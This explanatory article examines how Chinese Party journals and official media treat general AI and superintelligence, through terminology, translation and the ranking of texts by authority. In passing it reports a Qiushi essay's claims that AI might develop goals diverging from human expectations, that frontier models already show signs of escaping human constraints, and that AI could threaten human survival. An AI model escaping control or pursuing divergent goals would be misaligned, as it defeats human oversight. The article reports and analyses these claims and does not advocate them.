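# General AI and Superintelligence in Chinese Communist Party Journals, Party School Writing and Official Media

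## The publications, the leaders' statements and the Chinese terms

In recent years, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journals, newspapers and school for officials have published articles on general AI and superintelligence. General AI (通用人工智能) is AI that works across many kinds of task. Superintelligence (超级智能) is AI that exceeds human ability in every or nearly every respect. Foreign researchers, journalists and governments read the articles for clues to what China's leaders expect of the technology, because the leaders have said very little about it in their speeches and meeting reports.

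In November 2026 the Party's publications visibly diverged from its leaders' statements. Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), which said that AI might come to threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion". Four months earlier Xi Jinping had called for measures against loss of control over AI. He did not describe how control might fail or what would follow, and neither did the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, in its 2023 and 2025 statements.

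Whether the essay reveals a belief that the leaders hold but don't state depends partly on who published it and partly on what its words mean in Chinese. The most important distinction is between leaders' texts, which are issued in the name of Xi, the Politburo or the Party's Central Committee, and official commentary, which is everything else in Party and state outlets, including theory essays, newspaper opinion and Party School scholarship.

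### The publications

Qiushi (求是, "Seeking Truth") is a twice-monthly journal owned by the Central Committee, the body of about 200 full members that formally leads the Party between congresses. The Party appoints its editors, and officials read it to learn how the Party currently explains its policies. Qiushi's publishing house also produces Hongqi Wengao (红旗文稿, "Red Flag Manuscripts"), a companion magazine with more room for academics.

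The Central Party School in Beijing trains officials who hold senior posts or are about to take them. Since 2018 it has formed a single institution with the National Academy of Governance, which trains civil servants. The school edits a newspaper, Study Times (学习时报), mainly for officials and for teachers at provincial Party schools.

People's Daily (人民日报) is the Central Committee's newspaper, written for the whole Party. Party offices across the country subscribe to it, and it has an Overseas Edition for Chinese readers abroad. Guangming Daily (光明日报) also belongs to the Central Committee. The Party's propaganda department manages it, and its main readers are academics, teachers and scientists. Xinhua, the state news agency, is under the State Council, China's cabinet. It releases the official reports of Politburo meetings, which the other outlets reprint, so studies of leaders' statements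 usually rely on Xinhua's text. The PLA Daily (解放军报) belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Military editors produce it for officers and soldiers.

China Daily is an English-language newspaper for foreign readers, under the propaganda department. Global Times (环球时报), which People's Daily owns, is a tabloid on world affairs with a combative, nationalist tone and a mass readership. It also has an English edition.

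### What the leaders have put on record

General AI first appeared in the Politburo's published statements on 28 April 2023, in the readout (the official report of a closed meeting) of a meeting to review the economy. One sentence dealt with it: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. In English, China should attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide's post for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, identified this as the first Politburo readout to promote general AI.

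Two years later, on 25 April 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions, an expert lectures the members and then Xi speaks. The Chinese report, available in the Zhejiang Department of Transport's *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* ("Persist in self-reliance, emphasise application, promote the healthy and orderly development of AI"), is mostly about catching up. Xi told the members to face the gaps in basic theory and core technology, and to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. He also spoke of unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges".

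Specialists examined that phrase in short comments that DigiChina, a Stanford University project, gathered for its *Forum* after the session. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, wrote that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. They also found a whole paragraph on safety, which usually gets a sentence or two in such documents. It included a call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But Xi had not named any technology or described a scenario of harm. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was struck by how little had changed. She found no mention of large language models, general-purpose AI, AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI at human level) or superintelligence. The term that the Politburo had used in 2023 no longer appeared.

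Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is much longer than either readout. He gave it as head of state to an international audience, whereas in April 2025 he had spoken as general secretary to the Party's own leadership. In the bilingual text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining hands to build a just and equitable system for global AI governance"), Xi (2026) asked the conference four "questions of the times". The first is 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ ("When machines begin to think, how are human beings to get along with them?"). The other three concern security when algorithms take part in decisions, governance when technology strains ethics, and access when the gap between rich and poor countries widens.

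Xi then offered four proposals. Under the heading of risk, he called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take seriously its 内生和衍生 risks, which the official English translates as "inherent and secondary". 内生 literally means "arising from within", which is broad enough to cover both a model that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and one that invents facts or leaks data. In the same passage, he asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). He mentioned loss of control itself once, near the end, in a clause about improving measures to prevent it (防范失控的措施).

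These lines are a small share of the speech. Xi spent more of it on growth, open source, cultural diversity and help for developing countries, including 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not define loss of control, link it to any type of AI or suggest when it might happen. Still, his two phrases about control are more direct than the 2023 sentence, in which the Politburo mentioned risks without describing them.

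### The vocabulary

Eight Chinese terms recur in the commentary. The table gives their meanings and whether Xi used them in the July 2026 speech.

| Term | Meaning | In the July 2026 speech |
|---|---|---|
| General AI (通用人工智能) | AI that works across many tasks; either "general-purpose AI" or human-level AGI | No |
| Strong AI (强人工智能) | Older term for AI with human-level understanding, often taken to include consciousness or a will of its own | No |
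| Superintelligence (超级智能, 超级人工智能) | AI that exceeds human ability in every or nearly every respect | No |
| Loss of control (失控) | People can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system; more loosely, any runaway harm | Yes, once |
| Intelligence explosion (智能爆发) | Very rapid growth in AI ability, in the strict sense driven by AI improving AI; more loosely, a "burst of intelligence" | No |
| New quality productive forces (新质生产力) | Xi's 2023 term for growth driven by advanced technology instead of added labour and capital | No |
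| Ideological security (意识形态安全) | Protection of the Party's doctrine and its control of public opinion from rival ideas | No |
| Subjecthood (主体性) | In Marxist philosophy, the standing of a being that acts with purposes of its own, as opposed to a tool | No; 主体 appears alone, for economic "entities" |

Chinese authors distinguish the terms less sharply than a table suggests. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and China's approach"), a draft report by Tsinghua University and Alibaba, describes a leap from weak AI to strong AI and puts "general AI" in brackets after "strong AI" as another name for it. A philosopher who holds that strong AI requires consciousness could not treat the two as the same, because a system might do every office job in the country without being conscious.

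The word for superintelligence was fairly stable until September 2026. In January the People's Daily commentator Peng Fei interviewed the AI scientist Zeng Yi. Their article, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI") (Peng and Zeng, 2026), treated general AI and superintelligence as separate subjects that people discuss in different moods. In July, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University put "the age of superintelligence" in the title of a report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, for a forum at the same World AI Conference where Xi spoke. The word was in respectable use around the conference, so Xi's speechwriters almost certainly knew it, but its absence from his speech does not show that they rejected the idea.

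On 22 September 2026 President Trump announced that US officials would call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", which the Chinese news site Guancha translated as 超级智能 in *特朗普：美国官方将把“人工智能”改称“超级智能”* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An executive order of 29 September gave American regulators 60 days to write a legal definition, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Since that month, 超级智能 in a Chinese article about American policy may refer only to the AI already in use. A count of the word in Chinese newspapers would therefore rise after September 2026 even if Chinese writers' views had not changed.

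失控 has been used loosely for longer. In everyday Chinese a car, a crowd or a budget can be 失控 ("out of control"). *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026) ("Close the digital and AI divide, promote AI for all"), a Guangming Daily essay by two academics in Zhejiang, uses the word broadly. It proposes preventing the risk of AI 失控 by spreading knowledge, building capacity and negotiating rules together. Most of the essay is about teaching, networks and data for developing countries. These are sensible ways to narrow an economic gap, but they would do little about a system that resists correction, so the authors presumably mean that the effects of AI on society could get out of hand.

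The term 可控 ("controllable") can also mislead, because an English article that quotes Xi on "controllable AI" may be quoting a policy on chips. When Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to build a 自主可控 base of AI hardware and software, he was talking about supply chains. The editor of DigiChina explains that the phrase means free of troublesome foreign dependence. When Xi asks for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"), he is talking about how the technology behaves. 安全 covers both "safety" and "security".

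### Did the Politburo mean AGI in April 2023?

The term 通用人工智能 is ambiguous because of 通用, which means "for general use". Its ordinary opposite is 专用, "for a special use", and the Tsinghua and Alibaba draft uses this pair to describe AI moving from specialised to general applications. In that sense, a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions is already 通用. ChatGPT had been public for five months when the Politburo met. But 通用人工智能 is also the standard Chinese term for AGI. Heide notes that, depending on context, it is translated as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

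The choice of English term affected how the sentence was reported. *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), from the state broadcaster CGTN, used "general artificial intelligence" and presented it as another industrial sector, listed right after electric vehicles, charging piles, energy storage and the power grid. In Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Jiang and Feng used "AGI", explained it as a more powerful version of current technology, and reported that China's leaders had gone public with their concerns about its potential risks. The Chinese sentence mentions "preventing risks" but does not specify which risks.

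Officials' next steps favour the industrial reading. Within weeks, the Beijing city government issued measures with 通用人工智能 in the title. According to Heide, they dealt with computing power, training data and support for companies building large models. The officials carrying out the Politburo's wishes evidently took the term to cover the large models of the day. But the city's interest extended beyond chatbots, as the same plans included research on reasoning, agents and alternative routes to general AI, along with an interest in aligning models with human intent (人类意图对齐). The state-run Economic Daily, explaining the Politburo's sentence, defined the term by "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a definition that requires more than breadth.

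Zheshang Securities' *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023) ("What is worth noting in the Politburo meeting?"), a broker's note from the day of the meeting, uses the term in both senses. It defines the term as AGI, machines that think like people and do many kinds of work as people do, but then recommends that clients watch smart cars, smart homes, household appliances, buildings, medicine, elderly care and education.

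As policy, the sentence more likely refers to general-purpose AI, given its place in the readout and how Beijing's officials acted on it. Nobody outside the meeting can rule out that some members had human-level AI in mind as a distant aim. Even if they did, by using the verb 重视 ("attach importance to"), the Politburo committed itself to supporting a field without estimating how far the field would get, or when. The broad sense of 通用 is also common in later Party journal writing. Qing Yuan, for example, calls AI a 通用 disruptive technology, which can only mean one with uses everywhere.

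### Explosion or burst?

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would start a runaway series of improvements. Chinese writers often translate his phrase as 智能爆炸, using the word for a bomb exploding. Qing Yuan instead wrote 智能爆发. The word 爆发 describes the eruption of a volcano or the outbreak of an epidemic or war, and in business writing it can also mean a boom.

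The milder use is easy to find in writing on AI. In Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"), Yang Jianlei traces recent history from the 爆发 of deep learning, meaning the years when it took off, to the headlong rush of large models. The Tsinghua and Alibaba draft uses 爆发式发展 ("explosive development") for the spread of generative AI. According to jacquesthibs's post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), some Chinese readers took Qing Yuan's phrase in this weaker sense, as an "intelligence burst".

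The surrounding text suggests the stronger reading of 智能爆发. Qing Yuan writes that AI is capable of 自主迭代, "autonomous iteration", and that advanced agents already show continuing 自我进化, "self-evolution". The sentence containing 智能爆发 then links it to AI developing goals at odds with human expectations. Rapid self-improvement followed by divergent goals is a familiar sequence in the AI risk literature, and an author who meant only that the industry was booming would have had little reason to follow it.

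Qing Yuan's account differs from Good's argument because it never describes AI systems carrying out AI research, which drives an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. 迭代 is an everyday term for releasing a new version of a product, and "self-evolution" could refer to an agent that learns from its own mistakes without building a successor. The essay does not use 超级智能 or 失控, the two words that would have settled the matter. Qiushi's website republished the passage on 27 November as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?"), and the editors kept 智能爆发 without explaining it. "Intelligence explosion" is the better translation, provided that English readers do not assume it implies all of Good's theory.

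### What English adds and takes away

The grammar of this phrase leaves open whether Qing Yuan expects an intelligence explosion, but each English version implies a different answer. Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to supply one here. "In an intelligence explosion" describes something that may or may not happen. "In the intelligence explosion" treats it as expected, perhaps as under way. "As AI booms" refers instead to the present market. Qing Yuan uses words for "might" about the divergent goals and the threat to survival, but not about the explosion itself.

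The official translation of Xi's speech has a similar case. In the Chinese, Xi asks how people will get along with machines "when machines begin to think" (当机器开始思考). The English version, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, has "How to get along with thinking machines?" It omits "begin" and so presents thinking machines as already existing. The Chinese describes a change that is either under way or about to happen, without specifying which, since Chinese verbs carry no tense.

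Chinese experts decided for themselves when machines start to think. In *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026), published in People's Daily Overseas Edition a few days after the speech, Zhu Konglin, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, responded to Xi's question. He said that models which write plans, make preliminary medical judgments and operate equipment have already become thinking machines. He also discussed AI whose thinking might surpass that of humans, but he described current AI as an assistant with no standing as a subject, and he advised against both worshipping AI and panicking about it. He treated the question mainly as one of who decides and who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. Translating 当机器开始思考 as "once machines achieve thought" would make Xi seem to predict a breakthrough that Zhu believes has already happened, in a modest sense of "think".

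The English versions of the clause on loss of control differ more from the original. In Chinese it is the last part of a "the more, the more" construction: the faster AI advances, the more promptly (越要及时完善) people must improve the measures that prevent 失控 (loss of control). The official English begins "With AI advancing at a staggering speed" and continues with a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This is a fair translation, though it turns a rule about keeping pace into a description of the present. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, introduces the quotation with the statement that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". Recommending a precaution implies that something could go wrong, so the paraphrase has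 some basis, but it turns Xi's recommendation into a claim about what AI can do. He may well hold that view, but the speech does not contain it, and 失控 need not refer to an escape.

English can weaken a statement as well. "Risk prevention", the usual phrase for what the Politburo asked for in 2023, sounds like routine compliance, and a reader could miss that the Politburo applied it to general AI in the same sentence that first promoted the field. English can also make a statement stronger. In the summary above CSET's translation of the April 2025 readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi stresses the importance of "achieving superiority in AI". The Chinese is 赢得优势, which may mean winning an advantage over rivals and does not require overall supremacy. The summary therefore gives more support than the Chinese does to the view that Beijing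 is racing towards a decisive technology.

Chinese outlets also make such changes when no translation is involved. Xinhua's commentator article on the July speech, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) ("Let AI continually improve the well-being of all humanity and advance human civilisation"), repeats the four questions and the request for safe and controllable AI but drops the clause on 失控. In the speech, Xi had compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Within a day, Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) ("The dialectic of AI development and governance, seen through the fine-horse metaphor") kept the clause on 失控 and added that without reins such a horse might turn into a wild one, beyond human mastery. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had spoken of a "runaway wild horse" before the Security Council in 2023, so the wild horse was already established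 in official language when Xi left it out of his Shanghai speech.

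## How much authority an article carries

Xinhua's two treatments of Xi's clause on loss of control are weak evidence of what the leaders think, because the agency's own commentary ranks low among official texts. Specialists rank these texts by authority, which is the degree to which a text represents the views of the Party leadership and not only those of its author or editors. Foreign specialists on China once all read state media this way, according to ChinaFile's profile of *China Leadership Monitor*, a journal that still uses this method.

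### The ladder

*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), written for the US National Defense University, examines how China signals that it may use force. It ranks texts by the standing of the office that issues them. Among leaders, the general secretary, state president and premier come first, followed by Politburo members and vice-premiers, then ministers and heads of Central Committee departments, then provincial chiefs. It ranks statements by state bodies, chiefly the Foreign Ministry, on a separate scale.

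Editorials (社论) are the most authoritative form that People's Daily still uses regularly. Commentator articles (本报评论员文章) rank below them and carry the byline "this paper's commentator" instead of a person's name. Both express the position of the newspaper as an institution, and therefore of the Central Committee, which owns it. The paper's news reports and ordinary signed articles do not.

Swaine's 2012 paper *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* used a simpler scheme to sort Chinese reactions to American policy in Asia. Authoritative sources explicitly represent the regime's views. Quasi-authoritative sources convey the view of an important organisation indirectly, usually under a pen name. All other sources are non-authoritative, including signed articles, academic journals and everything in Global Times. Neither scheme separates scholars from interviewees,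 so the lower rows of the table are a rule of thumb based on how closely a text is tied to an office.

| Kind of text | How to recognise it | Whose view it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' texts | Speech, article or meeting report in the name of Xi, the Politburo or the Central Committee | The leadership's |
| People's Daily editorials and commentator articles | No personal name | The newspaper's, and through it the Central Committee's |
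| Pen-name essays by writing teams | An invented name, often a pun on an office | That office's |
| Signed articles by officials | Name and post | The official's, and perhaps the department's |
| Signed articles by scholars | Name and institution | The scholar's, within limits that editors accept |
| Interviews | Names of the expert and the journalist | The expert's |
| Reprints and excerpts | A credit or link to another text | The same as the original |

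One publication can carry texts from several rows. Most issues of Qiushi open with an article by Xi, which is a leader's text, but a professor's essay later in the same issue carries only a professor's authority. An article that Qiushi's editors issue in the journal's own name may carry some institutional weight that an ordinary signed essay lacks. Godwin and Miller name People's Daily as the sole channel for authoritative press comment on foreign disputes, which would exclude Qiushi, but their chronology of the 1978–79 crisis with Vietnam includes a commentator article from Red Flag, the journal that Qiushi replaced.

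Articles by officials are hard to classify. Godwin and Miller count ministers' published statements as authoritative within the hierarchy of leaders, but treat signed articles in People's Daily as non-authoritative. A minister's signed article on AI in that newspaper would fit both descriptions. It is probably best read as the ministry's position where it describes the ministry's work, and as the minister's own opinion where it speculates about the technology.

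Specialists also disagree about the "special commentator" (特约评论员, literally "invited commentator"). Godwin and Miller rank this byline below the ordinary commentator article because it does not clearly represent People's Daily. Tsai and Kao (2013), in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, rank it higher because the unit behind it may outrank the Party's propaganda department. Either ranking could be right in a given case, since the byline doesn't show who invited the commentator.

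### Pen names and writing teams

Party departments have writing teams (写作组) of journalists and officials who publish under an invented personal name. David Bandurski's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (China Media Project, 2022) explains the puns in these names. Zhong Zuwen (仲祖文) sounds like a shortened form of "article of the Central Organisation Department", the office that manages Party appointments. Zhong Sheng (钟声), which People's Daily uses for pointed comment on foreign affairs, means "bell tone" but sounds like "China's voice".

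Two of the pen names are relevant to writing about AI. Wang Xingping (王兴平) is a pun on "commentary of the Cyberspace Administration", the internet regulator that drafted China's main AI rules. Qiu Shi (秋石) sounds like the title of the journal Qiushi, and Tsai and Kao report a common belief that it stands for the journal's editorial department. A warning about superintelligence under either name would carry more authority than the same warning from a professor.

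Tsai and Kao give two reasons for the disguise. It lets Party insiders tell which unit wrote an essay while hiding that unit's disagreements with others from outsiders, and readers react less badly to a person's name than to a propaganda office's. Such essays rank above signed ones because they go through so much review that they are unlikely to contain a stray personal opinion. In Tsai and Kao's account, a former propaganda chief in Shenzhen describes six stages: discussion of the outline, drafting, an edit by the team leader, review by a standing committee, collective revision and the committee's final approval. One prize-winning article took two years and 14 rounds of editing.

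Specialists can agree that a byline is a code name with someone very senior behind it, yet disagree about who that person is and which side the articles take. In October and November 2010, People's Daily ran a series by "Zheng Qingyuan" (郑青原), a pun on a phrase about getting to the root of a problem. Tsai and Kao read the articles as hostile to political reform. A scholar at a government think tank told them that Hu Jintao, then general secretary, had organised the team to criticise his premier, Wen Jiabao, who was calling for reform. Bandurski noticed that one article twice used the term "political reform" and urged the Party to promote it. He attributed the series to members of the Politburo Standing Committee and did not rule out Wen himself.

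The byline on Qiushi's November 2026 essay is also hard to interpret. Qing Yuan (青原) matches the last two characters of Zheng Qingyuan, a byline from 2010, but the resemblance is too slight to connect the two. The name could be a pen name, since it also sounds like 清源 ("to clear the source"), or it could equally be a person's real name. Unlike Zhong Zuwen, it does not point to any office, and the journal gives no post or institution for the author. Without better evidence, the essay belongs with signed articles, though someone more important may have commissioned it.

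### Wording, placement and reprints

Analysts look at an article's wording as well as rank. Michael Schoenhals, a Swedish historian of Chinese politics, described in *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992) how the Party manages the set formulations (提法) that officials and editors use. Where writers are expected to repeat a phrase exactly, a small change can be deliberate. ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics* gives an example from 2012, when Party documents replaced "social management" with "social governance", revealing a shift in policy.

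Researchers can count how often official media repeat a term. In a later Carnegie Endowment study of a dispute with Japan (2013), Swaine compared how People's Daily and the PLA Daily used certain terms over two years. A rising count shows that editors are giving a subject more attention, but it is weak evidence of authority unless the texts are also sorted by rank. Godwin and Miller point out that phrases from China's formal warnings, such as "playing with fire", appear constantly in low-level comment, where they carry much less weight.

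For articles on AI, it is more useful to compare the article with the leader's text it quotes. In July 2026 Xi asked for AI to be kept under human control, and in the same passage, translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Qing Yuan repeats that passage almost word for word, without quotation marks, among the essay's remedies. Anyone who knows the speech will recognise it as the leadership's position. Qing Yuan also claims that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Xi's speech does not say this, so the claim has only the essay's own authority.

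An article's placement and column title help show its purpose. In June 2022, People's Daily printed a Zhong Zuwen commentary on page 2, after front-page coverage of new rules on the business dealings of officials' families. The commentary explained a decision the Party had already taken. Qiushi ran Qing Yuan's essay under the heading 关注人工智能 ("Focus on AI"), which marks a theme the editors wanted to cover rather than a policy announcement.

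Reprinting an article widens its audience but doesn't give it more authority. In 2022, a Cyberspace Administration social media account first published a commentary by Wang Xingping defending China's zero-Covid policy, and state media then circulated it. Its wide circulation suggested that editors thought the argument safe and useful, but the commentary still came from the Cyberspace Administration.

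### Low-ranking texts that feed policy

The ladder measures how well a text reflects views at the top. But Chinese policy also takes in ideas from below. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces three sets of rules back to their origins and finds that policy passes through a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine how the problem is defined. Scholars, companies, journalists and think tanks argue about solutions in the "world of ideas", and Party and state bodies turn some of the proposals into rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers, and in Sheehan's cases most of the work took place in the last two.

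The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began with the Party's worry that apps were choosing the news people read. While officials were drafting them, academics and journalists documented how delivery companies' software pushed couriers into dangerous schedules, and the final rules included protections for those workers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), deepfakes first drew public attention through face-swap videos, and regulators then asked policy analysts and technical organisations to explore possible rules. The technology company Tencent promoted the milder term "deep synthesis" (深度合成), which was used in the title of the 2022 regulation. None of the articles where these ideas first appeared would have ranked high on Godwin and Miller's ladder.

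Sheehan found no sign, as of 2023, that Xi was managing AI rules in detail. Xi had used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in a 2018 speech and left officials to work out what it meant. A scholar's essay on loss of control may therefore influence a ministry's future proposals even if it is weak evidence of what the Politburo currently believes.

Sheehan's evidence is biased toward ideas that succeeded, because he started from regulations that China had adopted and worked backwards. Presumably many more articles never influenced a regulation, but his method cannot show how many. His cases also concern news feeds, fake videos and chatbots, where officials could already see the harm. Nobody has yet traced a Chinese rule on superintelligence to an essay in a Party journal. There may now be less room for debate, because Sheehan observed that more and more subjects were treated as politically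 sensitive under Xi, and Xi has since taken up AI safety himself.

### Three examples

The January 2026 People's Daily interview on superintelligence carries the authority of an expert, the scientist Zeng Yi, speaking for himself in a paper whose editors were willing to publish his views. The interviewer, Peng Fei, is one of the paper's commentators, which can be misleading in English. "Commentator" is Peng's job title as a journalist, whereas a "commentator article" is an unsigned statement by the newspaper. This interview names both Zeng and Peng, so it is not a commentator article.

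The English excerpts confirm this reading. China Daily ran them in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), in a column called "From the Press", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own. The new English headline, "Better slow than sorry", sounds more like an official line than the original did, although the excerpts were further removed from any official body.

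Such interviews are still good evidence of what Chinese experts think. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, argues that intellectuals have considerable leeway where the top leaders have not settled on a view. Some repeat messages that officials have given them, but many of the statements it examines were made at Chinese-language events with no foreign audience, so they are unlikely to be part of a campaign to impress foreigners. Zeng could hardly have discussed Taiwan's status as freely in People's Daily as he discussed superintelligence, which suggests that the leaders had left the question of superintelligence open, whether or not they agreed with his answer.

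When a Central Party School scholar writes about strong AI, the byline may include the school's research centre on Xi Jinping Thought. The Party set up such centres at the school and several other institutions after its 2017 congress to study and promote Xi's doctrine. The centre is not Xi's office or a policy department, but an author who uses its name has reason to be careful, since an error would embarrass the centre. Some articles name the centre as author and the scholar only as the drafter (执笔), which commits the institution more than listing the centre as the scholar's affiliation.

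Parts of the same article can carry very different authority. Its quotations from Xi are leaders' language, and its explanation of them probably follows the approved reading. If the article goes on to discuss whether machines could acquire a will of their own, that passage is usually the scholar's own contribution. It may still have influence, because the party school's readers and students include the officials who would write the rules. Such writing is also far more open than what the school produced during the Cultural Revolution, when its writing team published political attacks for Mao's wife Jiang Qing and her allies under the name "Tang Xiaowen", a pun on "Party School writing".

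Nearly all of the short piece that appeared on Qiushi's website on 27 November 2026 comes word for word from the first part of Qing Yuan's essay, which had gone online 11 days earlier and is linked at the bottom of the piece. The byline is the name of a column, 是说新语, and a credit at the end names two people who planned the piece. Because no author is named, it might look like a statement by the editors of the Central Committee's journal.

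The web editors removed the opening quotation from Xi and the parts on international efforts and remedies, which included his four proposals. The warning about human survival therefore takes up a larger share of the shorter text. Someone searching Qiushi's site would find the warning twice and could mistake it for two independent judgments. The second appearance does show that the editors were still comfortable with the passage and willing to give it a new audience.

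### The method's record and its limits

The best-documented case of the ladder working is China's attack on Vietnam in February 1979. Godwin and Miller trace Chinese statements from July 1978, when provincial officials protested about border incidents. People's Daily published its first commentator article on the border crisis in September and its first editorial in November. The wording also hardened. In the November editorial, the paper told Vietnam "not to turn a deaf ear to China's warnings", and in another on 25 December it said that Vietnam had "gone far enough". Chinese troops crossed the border less than eight weeks later.

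The same signs appeared in four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004, and China did not go to war in any of them. In 1999 People's Daily ran six commentator articles in ten days and military leaders said they were ready to fight, but the warnings subsided within days of a diplomatic success at the United Nations. The signs showed how seriously Beijing took each dispute, but they would have been false alarms if read as forecasts of war. In Godwin and Miller's view, however, the warnings were meant to make war unnecessary.

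Readers also make mistakes when they ignore differences in authority between publications. In *Editorial Signals China Won't Back North Korean Aggression*, Morris (2017) reported for Fortune that observers were treating a Global Times editorial as a message from China's leaders. Miller had already told Swaine that nothing in that newspaper was authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial publication and does not speak for its owner, People's Daily. The editorial may have matched the leaders' position, but readers could not tell from it what that position was.

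Swaine's own study is the closest parallel to the problem with AI. He found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative comments on the American policy, nearly all of the official ones mild, compared with about a hundred low-ranking articles, many of them harsh. He concluded that senior officials had very likely received instructions to keep quiet, and that the leaders probably sympathised with many of the harsher criticisms. A reader makes the same kind of inference when they treat a Qiushi essay on human extinction as evidence of the Politburo's private beliefs. Swaine's guess was reasonable because Chinese leaders had long complained about American alliances. They have no comparable record on superintelligence, so their silence could as easily mean that they are undecided or seldom think about it.

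There is also little reason to expect the code to work as well outside diplomacy. A government that threatens force wants its opponent to understand, so it has a motive to keep its signals consistent. Someone writing a theory essay on AI has no such motive. The 88 Bar blog post *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* notes that Miller and Swaine's lists deal with international politics and not domestic issues, though it finds the general idea of ranking sources useful more widely. Domestic texts have puzzled specialists even when the byline claimed authority. In May 2016 People's Daily published a long dissertation on economic policy by "An Authoritative Person", and observers of Chinese politics argued about its significance, according to the Hoover Institution's *“Core” Leaders, “Authoritative Persons,” and Reform Pushback*.

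These forms change over time. People's Daily has stopped publishing the "editorial department articles" that once ranked highest, and in 1999 it revived the "observer" byline after about thirty years. It has also become harder for foreign readers to check their interpretation of a new byline, such as Qing Yuan, with people inside the system. Tsai and Kao relied on interviews with local officials and Party journalists to identify several writing teams. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) reported that journalists were struggling to get visas, American researchers faced more obstacles to fieldwork, and police had investigated or detained some non-governmental analysts.

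## AI as a productive force

Yang Rudai's *深入挖掘人工智能驱动的生产率增长潜力* (2026) ("Tap further into the potential for AI-driven productivity growth") appeared in Qiushi two weeks before Qing Yuan's warning about human survival. Yang, an economist at Peking University, discusses AI as a way to raise output and never considers that people might lose control of it. His approach is far more common in the Party's publications than Qing Yuan's. Writers who share it usually call AI a productive force (生产力), a term from Marxist theory, and connect it to Xi's "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力).

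### Productive forces in Marxist theory

Productive forces are people's ability to use and transform nature through labour and so produce material goods. This is the definition in Study Times by Ding Xiaoqin (2026), in *指导高质量发展的新的生产力理论* ("A new theory of productive forces to guide high-quality development"). Ding, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, lists three basic elements:

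- Labourers (劳动者) are the people who work.
- Instruments of labour (劳动资料) are the things they work with, chiefly tools and machines.
- Objects of labour (劳动对象) are the things they work on.

In a cotton mill, the spinner is the labourer, the spinning machine is the instrument and the raw cotton is the object.

Marxists distinguish productive forces from the relations of production, which cover who owns a mill, who gives orders in it and who receives the proceeds. They hold that these relations must suit the productive forces, and that when the forces outgrow them, society changes and eventually politics does too. Productive forces therefore matter far more in Marxist theory than the term, which sounds like industrial policy, suggests. Xi (2024), in *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*, gave this as his reason for introducing the concept of new quality productive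 forces, calling productive forces "the final cause of all social and political changes".

### From Heilongjiang to the 2026 Opinions

Party documents described AI as a source of growth before Xi introduced the term "new quality productive forces". In October 2022, the report to the 20th Party Congress listed seven "new growth engines", with AI second, between information technology and biotechnology. Yang Xiujun (2024) of Shanghai University quotes the list in a study of Xi's statements on AI.

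Xi first spoke of new quality productive forces in September 2023, on a visit to Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province with a lot of old heavy industry. He wanted scientific resources to go into emerging industries and "industries of the future". He discussed them again in December at the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting that sets economic priorities. He defined the term on 31 January 2024 at a Politburo study session, and Qiushi printed the speech that June.

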